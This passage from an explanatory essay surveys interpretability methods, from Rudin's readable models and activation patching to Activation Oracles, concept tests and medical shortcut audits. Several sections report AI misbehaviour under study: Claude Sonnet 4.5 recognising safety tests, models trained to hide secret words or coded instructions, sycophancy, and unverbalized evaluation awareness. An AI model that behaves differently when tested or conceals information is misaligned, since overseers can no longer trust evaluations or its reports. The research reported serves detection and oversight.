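Rudin's solution is to use models that people can grasp as a whole. In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalls an early project to find weaknesses in New York's power grid, using messy records that went back to the 1880s. The opaque model she tried first suggested repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose above that of the opaque models.

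Critics of this approach worry that readable models will usually be less accurate. Räz regards lost accuracy as itself a loss of truth, because the model captures less of what it is supposed to predict. On this view, choosing a less accurate but readable model would make the explanation more truthful at the expense of the predictions' truthfulness.

Rudin replies that in many high-stakes problems there is no such trade-off. Whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime depends so much on chance that the data can't support a complicated model. With noisy data, many very different models predict about equally well. Rudin calls these the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts. If the set is large, it often contains a simple model. Rudin and her collaborators have proved results of this kind for several types of noise. In a 2026 keynote reported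 by INFORMS (2026), she argued that people can therefore choose a model that fits what experts know about the subject.

This argument is strong for loans and parole, but it depends on the noise. A photograph of a spoonbill leaves little doubt about the right label, so the argument gives less reason to expect a simple model to match a neural network on images. AIhub's *aaai2022 invited talk cynthia rudin on interpretable machine learning* (2022) reports Rudin's view that all methods perform similarly on tables, but that neural networks were the only technique that worked on raw data such as images. Her lab is now developing readable models for images. In the 2026 interview, she says nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models. She also accepts opaque models when mistakes matter little or when a person can correct the output, as with the outlines of organs in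 medical scans.

Even when a model is perfectly readable, explaining its decision still requires choosing which question to answer. Anyone can read all nine weights of the bird model, but the importance of the pink body still depends on whether the alternative is a fox or a flamingo. A readable model does let anyone check by hand that the answers are faithful to it.

A feature might be essential to one good model and irrelevant to another. So Rudin's group examines the whole Rashomon set, rather than a single model, to find out which features matter to all the good models, to some of them or to none.

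### Solving tasks or understanding everything

The most ambitious proposal is to reverse-engineer a network completely, so that the result could serve purposes nobody has foreseen. In December 2025, Nanda announced that the Google DeepMind team was turning away from this goal. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and look for tasks on today's models to measure its progress.

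Nanda's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave in safety tests, but it had often realised it was being tested. The researchers recorded its activations on prompts that suggested a test and on prompts that suggested a real user, then subtracted the difference from the model's activations. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the results were informative again. This didn't require understanding the rest of the network, and Nanda says that years of work on near-complete reverse engineering had not helped.

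Critics of the new approach think it will favour the wrong research. Important discoveries often come from curiosity about questions with no obvious use, and a score can improve without anyone learning why. Methods that look inside a network also have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so a project that produced real understanding but no better score might lose its support. As a compromise, Nanda suggests letting researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, before they look for a task that shows they have found something true and useful.

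In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the original goal of fully understanding networks. Programmers often look for a fault by printing a few values at a time, which can be slow and misleading. With a debugger, they can stop the program and inspect it, and may discover at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a full understanding of networks would help in the same way, particularly when two explanations predict the same behaviour. Understanding why a safety method works would also help people predict whether it will still work on future systems that differ from today's.

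Gao admits that complete understanding may be impossible. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. But Gao also sees fast progress. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen of a language model's attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer result, as Gao partly concedes, because the team trained new models to be easy to explain.

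One reader of Gao's essay replied that a person can't hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind. The reader added that looking up only the relevant detail for each question wouldn't be enough, because a perfect answer would also have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changed the result. The reader saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than other methods. Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether there might be a good explanation for every small region of the data but none for the whole.

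For now, the evidence favours choosing methods by task. Task-driven work has produced usable results, while complete reverse engineering of a large model remains a hope. The hope is still reasonable, since a list of today's tasks can't include future ones. But Gao's comparison suggests a more modest idea of success. People who completely understood a network could answer any question about it, but they would still have to choose which one to ask, much as a programmer using a debugger chooses where to stop and which values to inspect.

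### A common framework

Other researchers try to unify the techniques without replacing them. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) proposes a General Framework for Generating Explanations, which describes any method as a combination of five operations: interpreting the data, reading the model's structure, recording its outputs, running any additional analysis, and selecting and presenting the findings. The question, the audience and the context are inputs to the whole process. Each claim in the explanation comes with a record of its source, assumptions and scope.

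LIME needs no information about the model's structure. It records the model's outputs for many altered inputs, fits a simple model to them as its additional analysis, and presents the simple model's weights. A rule such as "refuse if two payments are missing" might come from a model that imitates the bank's system in this way, or it might be the rule that the system actually applies. The two would look identical on a screen, but they fall under different operations in the framework.

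An accurate explanation can still lack the evidence needed to answer a particular question. A counterfactual search might correctly find that a higher income would reverse the refusal of an application, and record every calculation. If the applicant asked what to do next, the explanation would still need evidence that they could earn more. Similarly, a language model may turn findings into readable text, but any new claim it adds needs its own evidence.

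Zhong's framework unifies how people describe the techniques, and Zhong claims no more than that. A heatmap and a counterfactual can go through the same five operations and still answer different questions, and a complete record doesn't make an explanation faithful or useful. Han and colleagues unified eight methods more deeply by showing that they solve the same mathematical problem, but they also proved that none of the eight could be best everywhere. Zhong's framework still needs a more basic test of whether different people would use it to describe the same method in the same way, because only Zhong has applied it so far.

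## Stating the question when explaining a network's internal workings

An activation of 3.7 means little by itself, so anyone who inspects a network's activations has to choose what to compare them with. Researchers usually compare two runs on different inputs, so an internal explanation depends on the second input, much as a heatmap depends on its baseline.

### Copying activations between two sentences

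The standard technique is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a text in which John and Mary go to the store. The last sentence breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the language model GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". To find the parts of the model responsible, a researcher can:

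1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on an altered sentence, with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so that the right answer becomes "John".
3. Run the altered sentence again, but overwrite the output of one part of the model with the value saved in step 1.
4. Measure how far the model's answer has moved back towards "Mary".

The part is often an attention head, which carries information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the researcher repeats the last two steps for each one.

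A common measure is the logit difference, s(Mary) − s(John), rescaled so that 0 means the copy had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the original answer:

effect = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

For example, if the difference is 3 for the original sentence, −3 for the altered one and 0 after the copy, the effect is 3/6, or one half.

Researchers can also copy in the other direction, from the altered run into the original, to test which parts the model needs. The procedure above tests only which parts are enough to restore the answer. If either of two heads can supply the name, copying one head's original output into the altered run restores "Mary", but copying its altered output into the original run doesn't change the answer, because the other head still supplies the name.

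### What the altered sentence and the measure leave out

Both sentences above call for a name, so patching won't find the parts of the model that recognise that a name should come next. They cancel out, like the pink body of the spoonbill and the flamingo. Heimersheim and Nanda list several alterations, each of which traces something different:

| First two names | Who gives the milk | What the comparison traces |
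|---|---|---|
| John and Mary (original) | John | |
| John and Mary | Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| Mary and John | Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position, since the answer comes second both times |
| John and Mary | Alice | Whether a name appears twice |
| Alice and Bob | Charlie | All the parts involved in the task |

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how the choice of which names to alter in a prompt affects the results. Earlier research on GPT-2 small had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name into the output. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the name of the giver, patching detected at most one of the three. When they altered the first two names instead, almost every version of the technique detected all three.

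The measure also affects the result. Two other heads in GPT-2 small work against the right answer. When the giver's name was swapped, the logit difference showed both heads, but the probability of "Mary" showed only one. That probability was already about 0.03 in the altered run, so either head could lower it by at most 0.03.

Even how a word is altered can change the result. Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers where a larger model, GPT-2 XL, recalls facts such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. Adding random noise to the landmark's name gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared when they substituted another landmark's name. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training, and they recommend substitution where possible.

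### Circuits that change with the settings

Programs can automate this search by scoring thousands of connections and keeping the most important as a circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether such circuits could serve as the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Two competent analysts who study the same model with the same software should reach compatible conclusions.

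Mahale ran the search on the two-names task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. The settings included the kind of altered sentence, the measure and the rule for how large a circuit may be. About half the combinations produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where the behaviour happens and how many parts it involves. Pairs of these combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. In the most common claim (41.1%), the behaviour involved many parts in the early layers, and in the next most common (28.5%), it involved a few parts in the late layers.

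Some of this variation is legitimate, because changing the altered sentence or the measure changes the question. But fixing the measure only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, and fixing the kind of alteration left it at 70.9%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only the layer, they still disagreed 27.1% of the time. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the search results are more consistent than chance. The study covers one small model and one task.

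Circuits can also look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, changing only how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

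Mahale checked whether this could explain the conflicting claims, and found that pairs of circuits agreed on which examples they got right hardly more often than chance. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time. Two circuits with near-chance accuracy wouldn't agree much beyond chance even if both came from the same mechanism. But agreement beyond chance also stayed low for larger circuits, so weak circuits are unlikely to fully explain the low agreement.

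The altered input also matters more in some cases than in others. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that in a model of proteins, it affected the size of the circuit more than the core mechanism. But in *CircuitSteer* (2026), a search for features behind sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) failed completely when the comparison prompts weren't multiple-choice questions like the target prompts.

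### When several explanations fit

Better settings can't always produce a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found many circuits that reproduced each network's behaviour, and more than one interpretation of the same circuit. The explanations were therefore not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence did not single one out.

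*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for chance findings.

The paper repeats the experiment on BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, predicted this better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations, but the probe's result is harder to correct for. In a larger experiment, probes on the trained BERT beat guessing at every layer, but they were not reliably better at any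 layer than probes on 100 randomised copies. Even a random network gives each word its own list of numbers, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that BERT computed the sentiment.

The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | A result changes with the random seed or the sample of sentences |
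| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network badly |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read sentiment from a layer, and a researcher concludes that the network computes it there |

More data helps with the first of these, and comparison with a randomised network often exposes the last. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem and attributes it to two causes. Underspecification means many explanations fit the same observations. It mainly affects probes, feature attributions and sparse autoencoders, and restricting the permitted explanations, for example to simple ones, can help. Overdetermination means the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects patching and circuit discovery, and the remedy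 is to run more revealing experiments.

A tiny network from the paper illustrates overdetermination. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher tests each possible circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce every output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single one, because A and B are interchangeable. But suppose X is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1. The network outputs 1, as the circuit with both parts predicts, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A.

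### Objective once the task is fixed

To make such choices explicit, the paper treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network. A researcher has to specify which questions the simpler model should answer and how often each matters (μ), which explanations are permitted (E), and how to measure error (D). The best explanation is the e in E with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

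In the two-names task, we might ask what the model outputs when every part outside the circuit takes its value from the altered sentence. E would be the possible sets of connections, and D would be the gap in logit difference.

The paper argues that a network has no single correct explanation until someone fixes μ, E and D, and that the best explanation is then objective. Räz similarly holds that context may determine the question but not which answers are right. The tiny network supports this view. Three circuits are equally good if the only question is what the network outputs for each X, but one circuit is best if the questions include what happens when A or B is forced to 1, regardless of anyone's preference.

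However, an explanation can be objective without being unique, and when several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Researchers can also still choose a task that favours the explanation they already like, but under the framework they should disclose the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

A realist might object that the tiny network really has two paths, regardless of anyone's purpose in explaining it. According to the paper, a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true mechanism. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments would provide that evidence, and a description that correctly predicted the result of every experiment might be as unreadable as the weights.

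The framework also implies that narrowing μ can't make the best explanation unique, because at least as many explanations will answer a smaller set of questions correctly. But each question about the network still has a definite answer. Someone who only wants to know whether the tiny network would fail without A can switch A off and see that it wouldn't. For a reader with one specific question, running that experiment may be better than choosing between circuits.

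### Levels of causal evidence

The mismatch between measurement and claim has its own literature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position* (February 2026) that researchers should state what kind of causal claim they are making and match it to their evidence. They use three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate them with a model that sometimes refuses harmful requests:

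| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Someone can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run |

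Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. A successful intervention doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change will work against new attempts to trick the model. Joshi and colleagues place the usual evidence for sparse autoencoders at the level of association, although people often interpret the features as the concepts the model uses. Circuit discovery provides evidence at the level of intervention.

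They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for some claims about a single run, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is still hard to show that the change altered only the intended concept and that the result holds for other prompts.

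### Comparing methods on fixed tasks

A fair comparison of internal methods has to fix the question for all of them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) do this in *MIB*, a benchmark that supplies the tasks, the altered inputs and the measures. One part tests how well methods find circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark checks how closely circuits of various sizes reproduce the full model's preference for the right answer. The score is the average gap, so 0 is perfect. These are results for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

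| Method | Two names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, altered inputs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
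| Whole components instead of connections | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching, which is much faster than testing every connection. It does better replacing activations with values from an altered input than with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark also uses altered inputs to test the circuits. Information flow routes, which trace similar activations through the model without any intervention, did worse than random connections on two of the five tasks.

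A second score rewards parts that help the model get the right answer, rather than all the parts that affect it, and can reverse the ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports such a reversal on multiple-choice questions. Whole components did worse in the table than connections with integrated gradients (0.32 against 0.14, where lower is better), but they did better on the second score (1.69 against 1.05, where higher is better). The competition produced newer methods with the best scores on several tasks, though not in every case. One that traces whole paths through a model scored 0.02 on the two-names task in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

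Another part of *MIB* tests whether methods can find a concept the researcher named in advance, such as the carried 1 in addition. The benchmark replaces what a method identified as the concept with its value from another input and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For the carried 1 in Llama 3.1, a method that learns features specifically for the named concept was right 54% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 38% for sparse-autoencoder features. When the concept was the answer to an easy science question in Gemma 2, the figures were 88% and 70%. The addition scores may be low because Llama 3.1 adds in some other way, as Anthropic found with Claude, and so has no carried 1 for the methods to find.

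### Typing a question to a decoder

A newer approach lets people ask about activations in ordinary language. Researchers introduced this task, LatentQA, in 2024 and trained decoders for narrow uses such as describing a model's instructions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to answer any kind of question.

An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its input is a typed question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by placeholder symbols. After the second layer, a program adds a saved activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

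h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle then generates its answer as text. It trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about an assistant's hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. More than half required the oracle to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that concealed information. Some models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. When the secret was a coded instruction in the prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%. Across four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat all the earlier methods that examined internals. On three, they also matched or beat the best method of any kind, including prompting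 the model.

However, a correct answer may come from the oracle's own knowledge. Suppose someone extracts an activation from a model processing a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and asks the oracle which state is involved. The oracle could recover the word "Dallas" from the activation and use its own knowledge to answer "Texas", even if the original model hadn't yet identified the state. Researchers call this text inversion. The training doesn't prevent it, because the correct answers come from the text and the oracle is rewarded however it reaches them.

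One way to test an oracle is to ask about facts that aren't in the text and that it never learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them only a person's name. For three open models, oracles trained on the original models, which hadn't learned these facts, identified details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The oracles therefore read some information from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong, and they often answer even when they have little information. An oracle also doesn't show how it reached an answer. To find out whether the model being explained used "Texas", a researcher would still need an intervention, like Anthropic's swap of Texas for California.

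Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first half, but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435 (0 is chance), but the oracle still often invented details.

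The form of the question matters too. When Bauer and colleagues asked whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle nearly always answered "no" and was right 50% of the time. But in 83% of random pairs of one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic case, its score for "yes" was higher in the sycophantic case.

Asking the same question several times can also help. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. At least eight of ten answers agreed in only 19.4% of cases, but in those cases the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time. Agreement is less reassuring when the oracle might be using its own knowledge, since it would probably answer "Texas" all ten times. Training can also leave an oracle with blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports them for particular concepts in oracles trained on activations from models that had learned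 the secret-word game.

Researchers have begun using oracles to study whether models recognise safety tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The paper also reversed the two options and averaged the results, since an oracle may favour whichever option comes last. In some runs, the prompt instructed the oracle to answer with one of the two words. This prevents the oracle from rejecting the question because the model has no belief either way, a response van Fraassen would allow.

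## Where domain knowledge enters an explanation

Domain experts can contribute to an explanation by choosing the question, supplying the words for the answer, or judging what the answer means, even if they know nothing about machine learning. Anyone can type a question to a decoder, but knowing what to ask and whether the answer is a cause for concern may take years of training in medicine, chess or geology.

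### Choosing the question

The ornithologist who asked about a flamingo and the geologist who asked about a salt dome both knew which mistakes were likely, as dermatologists do with skin cancer. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues studied five programs that classify pictures of skin lesions. Some are designed to separate any malignant lesion from benign ones, but the researchers tested the programs only on melanomas, the deadliest form of skin cancer, and on harmless growths that resemble them, such as moles. The question became why a lesion was classified as a melanoma rather than as something that looks like one, which is the distinction that matters in a clinic. If the comparison had included healthy skin, a dark spot might have explained most of the answers.

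### Building knowledge into the system

Readers of a standard heatmap have to supply domain knowledge themselves. In *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021) point out that a layperson may not know why a feature would matter, and that some features, such as raw audio signals, are hard for anyone to interpret. Their survey covers methods that build domain knowledge into the model or the explanation method, and methods that use explanations to improve the model.

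In one biological model, each neuron represents a gene or an entry in a catalogue of gene functions, and the connections follow known influences between them. One film recommender searches for paths through a graph that links viewers, films and facts from IMDb, so it can present a path as the reason for its recommendation. Concept whitening replaces some of an image classifier's layers and retrains it so that certain directions in its activations line up with concepts people chose in advance, such as "aeroplane" and "person".

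Specialists can discuss such models in familiar terms. But an explanation that relies on the built-in structure partly repeats the designers' assumptions, as Oh and Jin noted about scientific models. Many people also need to explain a network that someone else has already trained.

### Testing a concept that an expert supplies

For a trained network, an expert can supply a concept as a set of examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. For the earlier example of stripes and zebras, a researcher can:

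1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction that leads most directly from the random side to the striped side is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how the "zebra" score would respond to a small step in that direction.
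5. Count the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

The fourth step uses the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's activations:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for picture x, and h computes the "zebra" logit from them. The last step gives the TCAV score:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

For example, suppose the layer has only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one picture is (2, −1). Then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so a concept with a tiny positive influence on every zebra picture has a score of 1.

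Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test eliminated "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras at one layer. To contrast related concepts, a researcher can replace the random pictures with dotted and meshed ones, so that v represents "striped rather than dotted or meshed".

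To check TCAV, the researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong. Removing the captions showed how much each network relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who saw heatmaps from two of these networks identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The medical example was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). Doctors grade it by looking for signs such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment. At level 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. But at level 1, the network was also sensitive to a sign that doctors associate with level 2, which was consistent with its tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the researchers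 said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight at level 1. Medical knowledge had supplied the signs to test, and recognising the error also required knowing which signs belong to which level.

The examples chosen for a concept may not capture everything its name suggests. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The closest matches were pinstripes, so the vector seems to represent business clothes as well as, or instead of, anything about running a company. Their method, TCAV, also can't discover a concept that nobody thought to test.

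### Finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

Sparse autoencoders reverse the order because they find the patterns before anything names them. Programs can do the naming. *MedConcept* (2026) matches each pattern from a medical image model with the most similar term in a medical dictionary, so every pattern gets a name even if no term fits well.

A stricter test is whether specialists can use a pattern's name to predict when the pattern will be active. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read automatically generated descriptions of patterns and predicted whether each pattern would respond to a given passage of text. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages, and the three errors were all missed responses. But the patterns came from the 60 that scored highest for interpretability, so the result is weak evidence about the others.

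Specialists can also take part in the training. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands, which they divide into Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on biopsies, then trained it further on 812 tissue samples on which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands. The program learned to predict what fraction of the three had marked each spot, so the training reflected their disagreements. Of the 2,048 features, 69 ended up with names from the pathologists' vocabulary.

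A second network used all 2,048 features to grade the cancer. Setting the named features for a Gleason pattern to zero eliminated between 49% and 98% of the network's predictions of that pattern. Each removal had a larger effect than any of 20 removals of randomly chosen unnamed features, matched in number and activity. The names also applied to biopsies from another hospital, where tissue with cribriform glands scored higher on the relevant features than tissue without such glands about 85% of the time.

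This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the grades depend on the named features. But at the lower end of the range, the network still made about half of its predictions without those features, so it could make them from features that nobody had named. Most of the features for two of the structures were also features for a third, because the pathologists often marked all three in the same places. The autoencoder's features also changed during training on the pathologists' labels, so the result describes a system built partly around their vocabulary rather than concepts that an existing network had formed independently.

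Other experiments suggest limits to naming. Klotz (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, created pairs of pictures that differ in only one attribute and checked whether the matching feature responded to the change. Autoencoders with more features sometimes did worse, and moderate sizes worked best. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, four pathologists annotated images generated to show what a network had learned about each type of tissue. They disagreed more about cancers that look alike. In such cases it is hard to tell whether the network's concept is vague or the experts' categories are.

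### Reading the result: shortcuts in chest X-rays

The chest X-ray networks that Oh and Jin discuss come from a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The researchers used the methods of recent papers to build networks that detect COVID-19. Their 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single American hospital. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models to allow for random variation in training.

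Some of the shortcuts that heatmaps highlighted were easy for anyone to recognise, such as arrows that appeared only in the positive images. But the heatmaps also highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use these to assess COVID-19, though a layperson might think them sensible places to look for a chest infection. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably responding to differences in how hospitals had positioned their patients. When the researchers moved the collarbone region to the top edge of an X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose.

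The researchers also trained a generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generator changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a sign of the disease, but it also altered the markers and borders of the images. So the networks could have learned real signs of disease, although the researchers attribute only a minority of the networks' performance to those signs.

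Collecting data from similar places didn't solve the problem. The researchers built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, and networks trained on it also did poorly on the other dataset. Good results at a new hospital wouldn't have proved that a network had avoided shortcuts either, because some shortcuts, like posture in Oh and Jin's second case, could work everywhere. A patient's sex could be another, since networks can recognise it from an X-ray and more men than women might test positive at every hospital.

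Even a radiologist reading a heatmap may miss a shortcut such as image sharpness, because it affects the whole picture and leaves no suspicious spot to notice. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks to detect specific shortcuts and found that positive and negative images in one popular dataset, which computer scientists had assembled, differed in sharpness and contrast. Three other datasets, which medical professionals had curated, showed neither difference.

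### Describing what changes in a skin lesion

The audit of skin-lesion programs avoided this limitation by using counterfactual images instead of heatmaps. For each program, the researchers trained generators to redraw a picture in two versions, one that the program would classify as benign and one as malignant, changing only things that affected the program's output. After discarding pairs with visible flaws, they used 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and 92 ordinary photographs.

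Two dermatologists looked at each pair without knowing which version the program had called malignant. They chose the version that looked more like a melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had seen 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into standard terms, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion. Dermatologists treat this as a warning sign, and so did nearly all the programs. The exception was ModelDerm, which associated darker pigment with harmless lesions in dermatoscope images, a type of image absent from its training data. Several programs also responded to recognised signs of melanoma, such as an irregular pigment network or a bluish-white veil.

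However, the programs also responded to the skin around the lesion. A program called DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, a phone app, rated them as more malignant. The researchers confirmed this by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. The largest effect was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. In one case, Scanoma wrongly classified a lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

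A layperson could have noticed that one image was pinker than the other. But they would probably not have recognised an irregular pigment network, or known that dark pigment is a good reason to suspect melanoma and a lack of skin grooves is not. Some findings remained ambiguous even to the experts. Brown spots on the surrounding skin may indicate sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. Darker surrounding skin made the programs more likely to predict a malignancy, but the experts couldn't tell from the images whether the programs were responding to skin tone or to lighting.

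### When the network knows more than the expert

In these studies, experts could compare a network's cues with what their profession already knew, but that comparison is a poor test if the network has found something new. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined models of CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and extracted 397 patterns that predicted later disease. Nearly half of the patterns found in the images were not consistently mentioned in the accompanying radiology reports. Such a pattern might be a new sign of disease, something radiologists notice but don't write down, or a by-product of how hospitals take scans.

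Chess is better for studying this problem because it is easier to check whether a move is good. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that grandmasters didn't have and teach those concepts to them.

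Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers took its activations at each step t of the continuation it preferred, z⁺, and of a worse one, z⁻. They then looked for a vector v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

This vector represents something the preferred plan has more of. The concept therefore comes from contrasting the two plans ("why this plan rather than that one?"), without a person having to name it.

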